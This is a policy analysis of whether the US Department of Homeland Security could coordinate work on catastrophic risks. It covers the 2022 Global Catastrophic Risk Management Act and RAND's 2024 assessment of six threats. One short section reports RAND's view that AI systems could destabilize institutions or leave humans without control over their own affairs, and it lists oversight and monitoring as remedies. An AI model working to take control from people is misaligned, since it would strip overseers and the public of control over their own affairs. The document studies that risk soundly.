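# The Department of Homeland Security as a Home for US Catastrophic-Risk Coordination

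## What a coordinating office would have to do, and why DHS is a candidate

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the US cabinet department that guards the country's borders, enforces its immigration laws, protects its infrastructure and manages the federal response to disasters. Congress created it after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. In December 2022, Congress also required DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the department, to assess the risk of events that could set back or end human civilization.

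Other parts of the government already work on particular catastrophic risks. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) tracks asteroids, the Department of Health and Human Services prepares for pandemics, and the Departments of Energy and Defense look after nuclear weapons. No standing office compares these dangers, divides the work among the departments and checks that it gets done. An office with those duties would be a coordination home for catastrophic risk, and on paper DHS comes closest to being one. Whether it could do the job in practice depends on what the job requires and what its offices can do.

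### Three legal terms

Congress defined the relevant terms in section 821 of Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. A catastrophic incident is a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption "in an area". Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is the potential for human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between global catastrophic and existential risk in RAND's first assessment for DHS.

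A hurricane that wrecks the coast of several states and empties their cities is a catastrophic incident. The rest of the country can send help, and the rest of the world keeps functioning. A pandemic that killed a large share of people on every continent and crippled trade and government for years would be a global catastrophe. An asteroid impact that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe. The existential category covers only human extinction, so if civilization collapsed permanently but some people survived, the law would class the event as a global catastrophe.

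All three terms describe consequences without specifying a cause, so a new disease could fall under any of them. The law does give example causes for a fourth term, "global catastrophic and existential threats": nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet collisions, abrupt and drastic climate shifts, and intentional or accidental dangers from emerging technologies. This term is broader than its name suggests, because a threat qualifies if it could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, even without harming civilization elsewhere. A long national blackout could therefore count. The wording matters for DHS because the department knows far more about American infrastructure than about human survival.

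Congress also assigned different work under the different terms, telling DHS to assess global catastrophic and existential risk and to plan relief for Americans caught in catastrophic incidents. A department could plan that relief well and still offer little beyond a report on global catastrophic and existential risk.

### What coordination consists of

An office coordinating work on catastrophic risk would have to assess the dangers, rank them and assign the work, not just hold regular meetings. It would first estimate how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do. It would then have to rank the dangers, because an analyst or a dollar assigned to one is not available for another. NASA can rank one asteroid telescope against another, but it has no reason to rank a telescope against a stockpile of vaccines. Finally, the office would have to assign the work, including work that falls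 between departments. A danger from a new technology may concern Commerce, Energy, Defense and Health and Human Services without being the main business of any of them.

A coordinating office that has no control over funding can only ask agencies to do the work it assigns. The United States has tried this arrangement. Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush set up an Office of Homeland Security in the White House and chose Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge to run it and coordinate the agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, critics in Congress complained that the agencies were resisting Ridge's oversight and that he had no authority over their budgets.

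The Gilmore Commission, a panel Congress had set up to study terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, had already proposed a different design in December 2000. According to *The Department of Homeland Security* (Painter, 2023), a Senate-confirmed director would have written the national strategy and used the budget process to coordinate some 40 parts of the government, without commanding any of them. An office coordinating work on catastrophic risk would have much the same job, applied to catastrophic risk instead of terrorism.

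Plans also need rehearsal, and somebody has to check afterwards that the departments can carry them out. COVID-19 showed what happens otherwise. Federal officials had written detailed pandemic plans between 2006 and 2016, including a DHS guide for critical infrastructure. According to Warrick and Durkovich (2020), in *Future of DHS Project*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, the government neither publicized nor activated them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* argued more broadly that pandemics and climate change had caught the government unprepared, and backed a Senate bill for an interagency taskforce. But a taskforce usually studies its subject and disbands, while ranking, funding and checking have to continue year after year.

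### The department

DHS grew out of a debate about coordination. The Gilmore Commission wanted a strategist with some control over the budget, while a second panel, the Hart-Rudman Commission, proposed in January 2001 to merge the scattered agencies into one. President Bush resisted a merger for months, then endorsed one in June 2002 and signed the Homeland Security Act that November. In 2003 the new department absorbed 22 agencies, including FEMA, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Customs Service. The merger gave the Secretary command over the agencies inside the department, but most of the government's knowledge of nuclear war, asteroids and disease is in agencies outside it. The Secretary has about as much authority over those agencies as Ridge had in 2001.

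DHS has roughly 272,000 civilian and military personnel, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 is $118.39 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Most of the staff work on borders, travel and law enforcement. According to Painter, in September 2022 Customs and Border Protection had 63,621 civilian employees and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, had 61,555.

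Most of the offices that bear on catastrophic risk are smaller. The Secretary heads the department and holds the legal duty to assess. Markwayne Mullin held the post in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Mullin faces lawmakers on cyber threats, immigration enforcement at House hearing*, 2026). FEMA, which leads the federal response to disasters, is the exception in size, with more than 20,000 employees (Aoun Angueira, *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA*, 2026). The Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as its head in August 2026.

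The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the protection of systems such as power, water and communications, working with the companies and local governments that run them. It had 2,671 civilian employees in 2022. The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, or DHS policy office, serves the Secretary at headquarters, where someone could in principle compare dangers for the whole department. The Science and Technology Directorate, which had 486 civilian employees in 2022, funds research. In their House testimony, *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Mullin and Edgar (2026) list the directorate's research subjects as border security and immigration, terrorism and other threats, cyber and infrastructure resilience, and basic tools.

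### Planning for all hazards

FEMA's mission statement, which Painter quotes, commits the agency to protecting the nation "from all hazards". A hurricane, an earthquake and an attack on the power grid have different causes, but each leaves people without electricity, clean water or a safe place to sleep. In all-hazards planning, planners therefore build capabilities that many disasters call for, such as moving supplies, sheltering families and restoring communications, instead of writing a separate plan from scratch for every danger. The 2022 law likewise lists basic needs that the population has whatever the cause of the disaster: food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety.

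The approach is attractive for catastrophic risk because it prepares people for disasters that nobody foresaw. Its first limit is that it deals with what happens after the event. Prevention nearly always has to be specific to the cause, so the skills needed to deflect an asteroid would not help stop the release of an engineered virus. Only prevention helps against extinction, because there would be no survivors to assist.

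The other limit is scale. Ordinary disaster relief draws on undamaged places to help damaged ones, and a global catastrophe might leave few undamaged. Congress evidently saw this difficulty, since it told DHS to plan relief assuming that state and local governments are largely inoperable and the military cannot do much to help.

### Six tests for a coordination home

Six criteria help to judge whether an office could do this work: the range of threats it covers, its time horizon, analytic skill, authority over other departments, staff and money, and durability.

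A coordinating office would first have to cover a wide range of catastrophic threats, because it needs to compare them to set priorities. An office that deals with pandemics and cyberattacks but never considers nuclear war cannot judge which of the three should get additional funding, and it will tend to favor the threats it knows. The law's list of threats, which runs from supervolcanoes to emerging technologies, is a reasonable minimum.

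The time horizon matters because some of these dangers build over decades, and others are unlikely in any one year but not over a lifetime. The 2022 law calls for estimates covering the next 30 years, but federal budgets cover only one, and DHS often gets its budget late. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that fiscal year 2026 was the department's 23rd annual funding cycle and the 19th in which Congress settled its funding more than a month late. Officials who do not know their budget for the current year will find it hard to defend spending on a risk that may never occur during their careers.

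Analytic skill is harder to find here than in ordinary disaster work. Insurers and emergency managers can estimate flood risk from past floods, but there are no past human extinctions to count, or past releases of a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. These risks have to be estimated from models and the judgment of experts who disagree, so the law requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, along with their uncertainties. DHS can hire outsiders to produce these estimates, as it did with RAND, but it still needs its own staff to judge their quality and keep the work current between reports.

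Whether the assessment changes anything depends on authority over other departments. The U.S. Code's list of officials whom DHS must involve in its assessment has sixteen named entries, including the President's national security adviser, the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and the head of NASA. None of them answers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The 2022 law gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, so DHS can invite other departments to take part but can do little more under this law.

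The office would need enough staff and money of its own, since a handful of analysts with other duties cannot track six kinds of global threat. It would also need influence over what other agencies spend, which Ridge lacked. DHS has had trouble linking policy to spending even within the department. Warrick and Durkovich reported in 2020 that its policy and budget officials did not work closely together, which leaves a strategy with no sure route to funding.

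The last test is durability, which may be the hardest to meet for risks measured in decades. A home for coordination has to outlast the President and Secretary who set it up. DHS itself has done so, but its funding lapsed on February 14, 2026, the fourth lapse of more than a week in its history, and its offices do not always last. It formed an office for countering weapons of mass destruction in 2017, but Congress dismantled that office in the 2026 appropriations act and spread its work across the department.

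An office is unlikely to do well on all six. A White House office can draw on the President's authority, but the next President can close it. An office that Congress creates by law is harder to close but may have little influence over other departments. DHS should be judged against these alternatives rather than against an ideal office.

### The case at first sight

DHS is a candidate partly because it already has the legal duty. Besides the 2022 law, its founding mission in the U.S. Code includes "acting as a focal point regarding natural and manmade crises and emergency planning". Unlike a policy council, it also has operational staff. In a pandemic, FEMA can move supplies while other DHS staff screen arriving travelers. The department also has ties outside Washington. Warrick and Durkovich argue that it is the department best suited to lead against nonmilitary threats, partly because so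 much of what needs defending belongs to states, localities and private companies. In *Redefining Homeland Security*, a study for the Center for American Progress, Rudman, deLeon and colleagues (2021) are much more critical of DHS, but they also find that no other department has its record as a bridge between federal and local officials. Because Warrick and Durkovich are both former DHS officials, agreement from a more critical study strengthens their case. Both reports, however, describe what DHS could do after major reform.

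The department's purpose counts against it. The first three items in its legal mission all concern terrorism. Rudman and colleagues observe that DHS "plays a supporting role nearly everywhere but rarely leads"; Health and Human Services, for example, leads on pandemics. The department's current priorities are even further from global risk. The President's 2027 Budget's *Department of Homeland Security* chapter maintains investment in border security and immigration enforcement while "returning other mission sets to core functions", and in their testimony on that budget Mullin and Edgar begin with the border and do not mention the 2022 law. The department's disaster work does not make up for this lack of attention to global risk. The largest sum in its 2027 request outside the ordinary running of its agencies is $28.38 billion for the Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for familiar kinds of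 major disasters. Governors and members of Congress ask for help with those disasters every year, but there is no similar political pressure to prepare for a supervolcano.

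## The 2022 law that gave DHS the assessment

The legal duty that makes DHS a candidate comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Its sponsors, Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, first meant to give that duty to the President. They introduced the bill as S. 4488 on June 23, 2022. Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Portman was its senior Republican.

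In the committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Portman argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared". The release also named AI systems gone awry, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares.

### From the President to the Secretary

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the official print of the bill, would have given the President 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. A senior representative of the President and FEMA's Deputy Administrator for Resilience would have co-chaired it. With the committee's support, the President would have sent Congress the risk assessment, a review of whether the government could keep working through a global catastrophe, and a strategy for meeting the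 population's basic needs. DHS would have sat on the committee and led an exercise to test the strategy.

The senators took up the bill on August 3. They replaced its text with a version by Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and approved it by voice vote. The new text drew on technical advice from federal agencies, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022). The new version kept the President in charge and required an assessment every ten years, whereas the June bill had required only one.

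It also loosened the timetable. The June bill gave the President a year to write the relief strategy, 90 more days for a plan to carry it out, and another year for a national exercise with states, tribes and infrastructure companies. The August text made the strategy an annex to existing federal plans and set no deadline for it.

By October 11 the duty had moved to DHS. That day, Senator Jack Reed filed an amendment to the annual defense bill on behalf of Peters and Portman. The amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2022), has the Secretary of Homeland Security conduct the assessment and consult other departments and the head of FEMA. It no longer includes the interagency committee. The final law made the FEMA Administrator a joint lead and directs the two officials to "coordinate" an assessment, whereas the October text had the Secretary "conduct" one.

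The change moved the duty from an official who can give orders to other departments to one who cannot. Neither the amendment nor the committee's report on S. 4488 gives a reason for it. The amendment placed the Act among other homeland security measures, in a division named after Peters and Portman's committee. The sponsors may have found the Act easier to pass as instructions to a department their committee oversees, but that is a guess.

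Public descriptions of the bill did not keep up with changes to its text. A Senate panel's summary of the defense bill still described an interagency committee on December 7, as the news site ExecutiveGov reported the next day. The Senate committee's formal report, filed on December 13, explains S. 4488 as the senators had approved it in August, so it is a poor guide to the law that Congress passed.

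The White House (2022) announced that the President signed the defense bill on December 23. The bill authorized $847.3 billion for national defense, according to the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement* (2022). The catastrophic-risk act takes up nine of the bill's sections. The table shows the main provisions in each of the four texts.

| Provision | June bill | August committee text | October amendment | Law |
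|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | President, with an interagency committee | President, with an interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary, with the FEMA Administrator |
| Frequency of the assessment | Once | Every 10 years | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| Director of National Intelligence on the list of participants | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
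| Review of continuity of government | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for the relief strategy | One year | None | None | None |
| Duty to publish the relief strategy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leader of the exercise | DHS | DHS | DHS | FEMA Administrator |
| Clause denying the Secretary new authority | No | No | No | Yes |

Losing the intelligence provisions weakens the assessment most for threats that are kept secret. It takes intelligence agencies to find a foreign biological weapons program, whereas astronomers can look for asteroids in the open. The law still lets DHS invite those agencies as "other stakeholders", but the Federal Bureau of Investigation is the only one it lists by name. The law also does not require anyone to judge whether existing warning systems would detect a growing danger in time.

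Between October and December, the drafters also rewrote the definition of a global catastrophic or existential threat. The October text covered dangers that could do serious harm to civilization "at the global scale" or lead to human extinction. The final definition leaves out "at the global scale" and the reference to extinction, and adds the failure of critical infrastructure. The report to Congress must still cover existential risk.

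### The assessment and the report

Section 822 requires the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator to work with senior designees from across the government. The officials listed in the U.S. Code correspond fairly closely to the dangers being assessed. The list pairs the Secretary of the Interior with the director of the Geological Survey, which monitors volcanoes; the Secretary of Energy with the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security; and the Secretary of State with the Under Secretary for arms control. The October list also included the chair of the Federal Reserve, but the final law does not.

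The law has no procedure for settling disagreements among these officials. The Secretary and the Administrator can put the competing views in the report or choose between them.

Besides the 30-year estimates of total risk, Section 823 requires the report to analyze the most worrying threats one by one, list all potential threats, including very unlikely ones, and explain the risks in both technical and lay terms. The Secretary must also describe what limits the department's ability to assess these risks, and how more research, money or authority would help.

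The law requires DHS to estimate the likelihood and consequences of each major threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it requires a cumulative estimate without that exception. This is odd because a total normally depends on its parts. If six independent dangers each had a 1 percent chance of striking within 30 years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent. Without the six individual estimates, experts would have to guess the total directly.

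The report must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly, and explain why. The October text asked for a 30-year forecast, but the final law cut it to ten. DHS must still estimate the level of risk over a generation, but ten years is a short time to see how a slow-building danger changes.

Most of the report concerns measurement. The Secretary must propose ways to assess the risks better in future and recommend any legislation that would support "evaluation and assessment". The list of required contents does not include proposals for making a pandemic or a nuclear war less likely. The Secretary could add them under the final item, "other matters deemed appropriate", but the report would comply with the law without them.

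The first report was due by December 23, 2023, and the next is due ten years later, in 2033, although DHS may update its work sooner. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose likelihood hardly changes in a decade, but much too long for emerging technologies, which are on the same list of threats.

The report goes to four congressional committees: the Senate's homeland security and armed services committees, and the House's transportation and armed services committees. It does not go to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The August text required an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed. The final law dropped this requirement, although the 2024 assessment is public.

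### Relief when the usual helpers are missing

Section 824 covers catastrophic incidents inside the United States. The Secretary, together with FEMA and the other departments, must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans set out how federal agencies work together before, during and after disasters. The annex must include a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, for working with states, companies and charities, and for obtaining relief from allied countries.

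It must also promote "non-reliance on government relief", which in practice means preparing households and towns to manage on their own for a while. The U.S. Code lists some ways to do this: public alerts when a threat is rising, larger domestic supplies of essential goods, and campaigns that tell people what help to expect.

The annex differs from ordinary disaster planning in its assumptions. Planners must assume that state and local governments can barely function, that the military is at war or otherwise unable to help much, and that several layers of infrastructure have failed, possibly including transportation, communications, energy, health care and water. They must also assume that the emergency exceeds what states and localities can handle under the Stafford Act, which lets the president declare an emergency or major disaster and release federal aid through FEMA.

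A cyberattack that blacked out much of the country during a war would fit this description. Water pumps would stop, governors might lose contact with their own agencies, and the troops who might otherwise deliver supplies could be overseas. In an ordinary disaster, the federal government sends help after a governor asks for it, but under the annex's assumptions there may be no governor able to ask.

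The requirements are hard to reconcile with the assumptions. The strategy has to describe how Washington would work with state relief agencies and the National Guard, so planners must rely partly on institutions they must also assume are failing. Allied relief is a similar problem, because in a global catastrophe the allies would have their own populations to feed. The annex would be most useful in an extreme national disaster.

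Three further sections of the public law, which the U.S. Code prints as notes after section 824, are meant to make the annex something the government can carry out. The FEMA Administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year after the annex is added. Within a year of the exercise, the Secretary must report to Congress on how the strategy was developed and how the exercise went. The Secretary must also recommend ways to fill gaps in preparedness and any new powers agencies need to carry out the strategy.

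The recommendations and the annex have no deadline. The exercise and the follow-up report do, but their deadlines depend on the annex. If DHS never wrote the annex, it could argue that the exercise and the report were never due.

### Coordination without new authority

Section 825 preserves FEMA's existing authority over civilian emergencies. Subsection (b) limits the Secretary's new authority to coordinating the assessments and reports.

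If the next assessment found that engineered pathogens were the most serious danger and that some remedies were cheap, the Secretary could ask Health and Human Services for information and put the finding in the report. But this law would not let the Secretary order the department to change its research rules, move money to it from an asteroid program, or require private companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Any of these steps would need another existing law, an order from the President, or a new act of Congress.

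The clause leaves intact the Secretary's powers under other laws, including command of the agencies inside DHS. Some of these powers matter in a crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, the President or the Secretary may assign FEMA to coordinate the federal response to incidents outside the Stafford Act. But that authority concerns response and would be of little use for reducing a danger years in advance.

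The exception in section 825(b) covers assessments and reports, and an annex to an operational plan does not seem to be either. On a plain reading, Congress required the Secretary to write the annex but gave the Secretary no new power to obtain other departments' contributions. The Secretary would have to rely on existing authority over federal plans and on the other departments' willingness to take part.

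The Act also does not create an office. Peters and Portman's October amendment would also have set up a DHS Economic Security Council, chaired by the head of the DHS policy office, to meet at least every quarter and brief Congress every 180 days for four years. Its catastrophic-risk part did not provide for a council, chair or regular meetings, and the final law added none.

None of the Act's nine sections authorizes money for the assessment. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what it would cost agencies to carry out S. 4488, according to the cost estimate in the Senate committee's report. DHS therefore has to staff and fund the assessment from its ordinary budget, where the assessment competes with work that has annual deadlines.

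Of the work a coordination home would need to do, the Act covers assessment reasonably well and the rest hardly at all. It requires DHS to identify the most concerning threats, a step toward ranking them, but not to say which should get additional funding first. It has no mechanism for assigning work across departments, and its only check on whether departments can do their part is an exercise about relief.

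### The annex and the exercise since 2022

RAND published the assessment in 2024, after the deadline for the first report had passed. As of December 2026, there is no readily available public copy of the annex or announcement of an exercise to test it. The law allows DHS and FEMA to keep the annex to themselves, so they may have finished it, or they may not have started.

An exercise could also have taken place with little public record. FEMA runs a large National Level Exercise every two years, and the reports on the results are not public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). That overview, updated in July 2026, does not link any exercise to the 2022 Act. The 2024 exercise simulated a large hurricane in Hawaii and cyberattacks in Guam that worsened the supply problems. The 2026 exercise, which began in April and runs into 2027, covers the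 consequences of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The 2026 scenario overlaps with the annex's assumption of failing infrastructure. The annex is unusual because it also assumes that state governments have stopped working and the armed forces are unavailable, and the published descriptions of the two exercises mention neither condition. FEMA might have tested those assumptions in a smaller exercise, which the law appears to allow because it requires only "an exercise as part of the national exercise program."

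According to the Congressional Research Service, the priorities of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials that meets at the White House, often guide the design of FEMA's largest exercises. A FEMA Administrator who wanted to use one of them to rehearse the collapse of state governments would probably need the White House to agree.

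## What the 2024 assessment found and how it was made

RAND's 2024 assessment is the only full test so far of DHS in the job the 2022 law gave it. FEMA and the department's Science and Technology Directorate commissioned the analysis from outside researchers at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND, a nonprofit research institute, runs for DHS.

### Who did the work

The center is a federally funded research and development center, a private body that gives a government department independent analysis under contract. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary set up such centers through the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, according to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024). The center takes on each task by separate agreement with DHS. The assessment was one of these tasks, and the directorate sponsored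 it.

Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan led a team of 19 authors. Twelve of them worked on individual threats: three on supervolcanoes, one on asteroids and comets, and two on each of the others. Baruch Fischhoff, a prominent scholar of how people judge risk, was one of two peer reviewers.

How much the rest of the government took part is less clear. In their acknowledgments, Willis and colleagues thank several people at DHS and FEMA and one at Health and Human Services. They identify nobody from State, Defense, Energy or NASA, all of which the law required DHS to involve, though they also thank "many others unnamed". The report carries the usual notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion, so its findings do not commit DHS, let alone the Defense Department.

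RAND announced the report on October 31, 2024, in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the legal deadline.

### How the researchers judged the risks

The six threats came from the law's list of examples. The team narrowed "emerging technologies" to artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. Severe solar storms, which the bill's sponsors had mentioned, appear only as a worked example of how to manage a risk.

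Willis and colleagues searched scientific databases by keyword and synthesized the unclassified research they found. This works well for volcanoes, since geologists publish their evidence, but it misses some of the best evidence on nuclear war plans and biological weapons programs, which is secret.

For each threat, the team asked how it could lead to a global disaster, what the effects would be, how good the evidence is, how the risk might change within ten years and what could reduce it. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it destroyed institutions everyone else relies on.

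Risk analysts often multiply likelihood by consequence so they can compare different dangers. For example, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that would kill 100 million people equals 10,000 expected deaths a year. The team decided against making such numbers their main product because the evidence is thin and differs in kind from threat to threat. Advanced AI is new, and the last known supereruption took place about 26,000 years ago. One percentage might come from a geological record and another from a guess about what a president would do in a crisis, and comparing them directly would hide that difference.

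They also doubted that structured expert elicitation, in which analysts systematically question specialists to obtain numerical judgments, would work for new or poorly understood risks. Yet the report includes the results of such exercises for nuclear war and the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet. Their caution is reasonable for any single number, but it leaves an official who has to divide a budget between asteroids and AI without a common measure for comparing them.

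### The natural threats

The team found that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The increase comes from human activity. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes to stay the same, and the risk from asteroids and comets to stay the same or fall.

A supereruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometers of material. Willis and colleagues put the chance of one at about 1 in 15,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 500 over 30 years. That figure is uncertain, and published estimates of the average gap between supereruptions range from 14,300 to 714,000 years. The estimates have shortened as geologists have learned to allow for deposits that erosion destroyed or that nobody has found. One recent study has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

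Most of the deaths would come later and far from the eruption. Sulfur in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet for up to three years, and failed harvests might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. The assessment assigns low confidence to that range because little peer-reviewed research supports it. An eruption in the central United States could also bury perhaps 95 percent of the country's soybean and corn farming in ash. The assessment identifies no credible way to prevent an eruption, so warning and evacuation are the main defenses.

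The estimates are firmest for asteroids. An asteroid about 30 meters across, big enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth roughly once a century. One of 300 meters could devastate a country and hits about every 100,000 years, while one of 3 kilometers would do global damage and hits about every 10 million years. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometer that could hit the Earth, and none of them is a danger for the next century or more. Comets are harder to spot in time, but they account for less than 1 percent of the impact risk.

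By these figures, a supereruption is several hundred times as likely in any given year as the impact of a 3-kilometer asteroid. A coordinating office would want to ask whether federal spending on the two dangers makes sense given that difference.

### War, disease and climate

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions more through famine and collapse. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 percent, and the 2024 assessment presents several without choosing among them. The mathematician Martin Hellman estimates the risk at about 1 percent a year. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 percent, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 4 percent. Willis and colleagues expect the risk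 to rise over the decade as arsenals grow and arms control weakens.

According to the 2024 assessment's chapter on nuclear war, extinction is very unlikely. By its calculations, hitting each city of more than 10 million people with 50 small warheads would put less than 165 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, compared with 750 million tons or more from the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. To kill everyone, a state would have to build and use an arsenal for that purpose. The report's summary leaves out this condition and lists extinction as a possible result of ecological damage, so officials who read only the summary will get a darker picture than the chapter supports.

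The team expects natural outbreaks to become two to four times as frequent through 2100, because people travel more and push further into wildlife habitats. A pandemic like COVID-19 might then come every 25 to 50 years. A hypothetical disease that infected a quarter of humanity and killed a tenth of those infected would cause 200 million deaths. The team considers that a terrible outcome but probably not a threat to human survival.

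RAND's 2024 assessment ranks natural pandemics above deliberate ones for the next decade. An engineered virus would mutate as it spread and might lose the qualities its makers wanted. In one experiment, researchers altered a dangerous bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air, and the altered virus no longer killed them. The assessment also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's very different estimates for the next hundred years: a 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, against 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Ord and RAND differ partly because he considers the worst possible outcome over a century, while RAND considers the likelier outbreaks of the next ten years. RAND's team accepts that deliberate pandemics could become as great a risk as natural ones later in the century.

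The most detailed probabilities are for climate change, though they cover temperature rise rather than disaster. Under current policies, warming has a more than 90 percent chance of exceeding 2°C this century and about a 1 percent chance of exceeding 4°C. The team expects warming above 2°C to be catastrophic for some regions but not for the world as a whole. Most economic forecasts estimate a loss of 1 or 2 percent of output by 2100, but some recent studies estimate 10 to 20 percent, and a few estimate more than 50 percent. The risk will grow over the decade whatever governments do, because past emissions have already made further warming unavoidable.

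### Artificial intelligence, then and now

The assessment calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". Its authors expect AI to amplify other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and think AI systems could destabilize governments and infrastructure or leave humans without control over their own affairs. They found little evidence from experience and little rigorous modeling. The risk seemed to be increasing, but they could not tell by how much.

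The 2024 assessment's options for reducing the risk from AI include human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring of systems after release, and a pause in development until safety rules exist. It describes response and recovery, FEMA's specialty, as not applicable because the ways an AI catastrophe might unfold are too uncertain.

These findings describe the AI of 2023 and 2024, and an official who relied on them today would have an outdated account of the fastest-changing threat on the list. By December 2026, AI models were working as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The pandemic chapter is also affected, because it relied on a 2023 RAND study in which a language model gave confused advice about making a biological weapon. Newer evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance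 in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) found that help from AI made no significant difference to how many of 153 novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. But Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### The recommendations

Willis and colleagues make five recommendations. Governments should build comprehensive risk assessments into their management of these dangers, fund a coordinated research program, and write plans where the evidence is good enough to support them. They should also work more closely with other countries and adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove.

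The advice to match planning to evidence is the most useful of these. Astronomers know what a small asteroid would do to a city, so emergency managers can prepare an evacuation plan with steps that depend on how much warning they get. Nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would begin, so a detailed plan for one would be mostly guesswork. Research and options that officials can change later make more sense for AI.

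The summary addresses all five recommendations to "the United States and other countries" without naming a federal department to carry them out, estimating their cost or setting a date. The assessment also states that it belongs to the early stages of managing a risk, and it leaves others to judge which risks are tolerable and which remedies should come first. The government most needs a home for coordination when making those decisions.

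### The report against the law

RAND describes its study as input to FEMA's response to the law, so DHS may have sent Congress further material. The table compares the public report with the contents Congress required.

| Required by the law | In the public report |
|---|---|
| Total global catastrophic and existential risk over 30 years | Absent from the team's list of tasks and from the summary |
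| Likelihood and consequences of each major threat, where feasible | Frequencies for asteroids and supervolcanoes; ranges for nuclear war; temperature probabilities for climate change; mainly trends for pandemics; deep uncertainty for AI |
| A list of all potential threats, however unlikely | Scenarios within the six chosen threats |
| Technical and lay explanations | Provided, with overview tables and a glossary |
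| Limits on DHS's ability to assess, and how research, money or authority would help | Gaps in knowledge and research needs; the list of tasks omits money and authority |
| A ten-year forecast with reasons | A direction for each threat, mostly without numbers |
| Ways to assess the risks better in future | A common framework and a call for coordinated research |
| Legislation to support assessment | None among the summary's five recommendations |

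The report's explanations are good, and Espinosa, Lathrop and colleagues condensed it into a 12-page brief. It also goes further than the law required by setting out ways to reduce each risk. It is weakest on DHS itself. A research contractor can say where volcano science is limited, but it would find it awkward to tell Congress that its client lacks money or legal authority. The Secretary would have to make that case, and the public report does not include it.

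The report departs most clearly from the law by omitting a 30-year total. A rough calculation with its own figures shows why the team might have avoided giving one. Hellman's estimate of 1 percent a year implies a 26 percent chance of a large nuclear war within 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰), while the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 0.83 percent. Adding the 0.2 percent chance of a supereruption, and treating the two dangers as independent, gives a total of about 26 percent with Hellman's estimate and about 1 percent with the superforecasters', excluding AI and pandemics. The two nuclear estimates are also based on different definitions of the event.

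Even so, a wide range would have been more useful than no total. It would have shown Congress that the total depends almost entirely on nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and that better volcano statistics would hardly change it. The law called for uncertainties along with the estimates, so DHS could have given such a range without overstating what it knew.

### Pielke's reading

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about climate policy, responded within two weeks in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). He judged the report well done and stressed that it does not name climate change as an existential risk.

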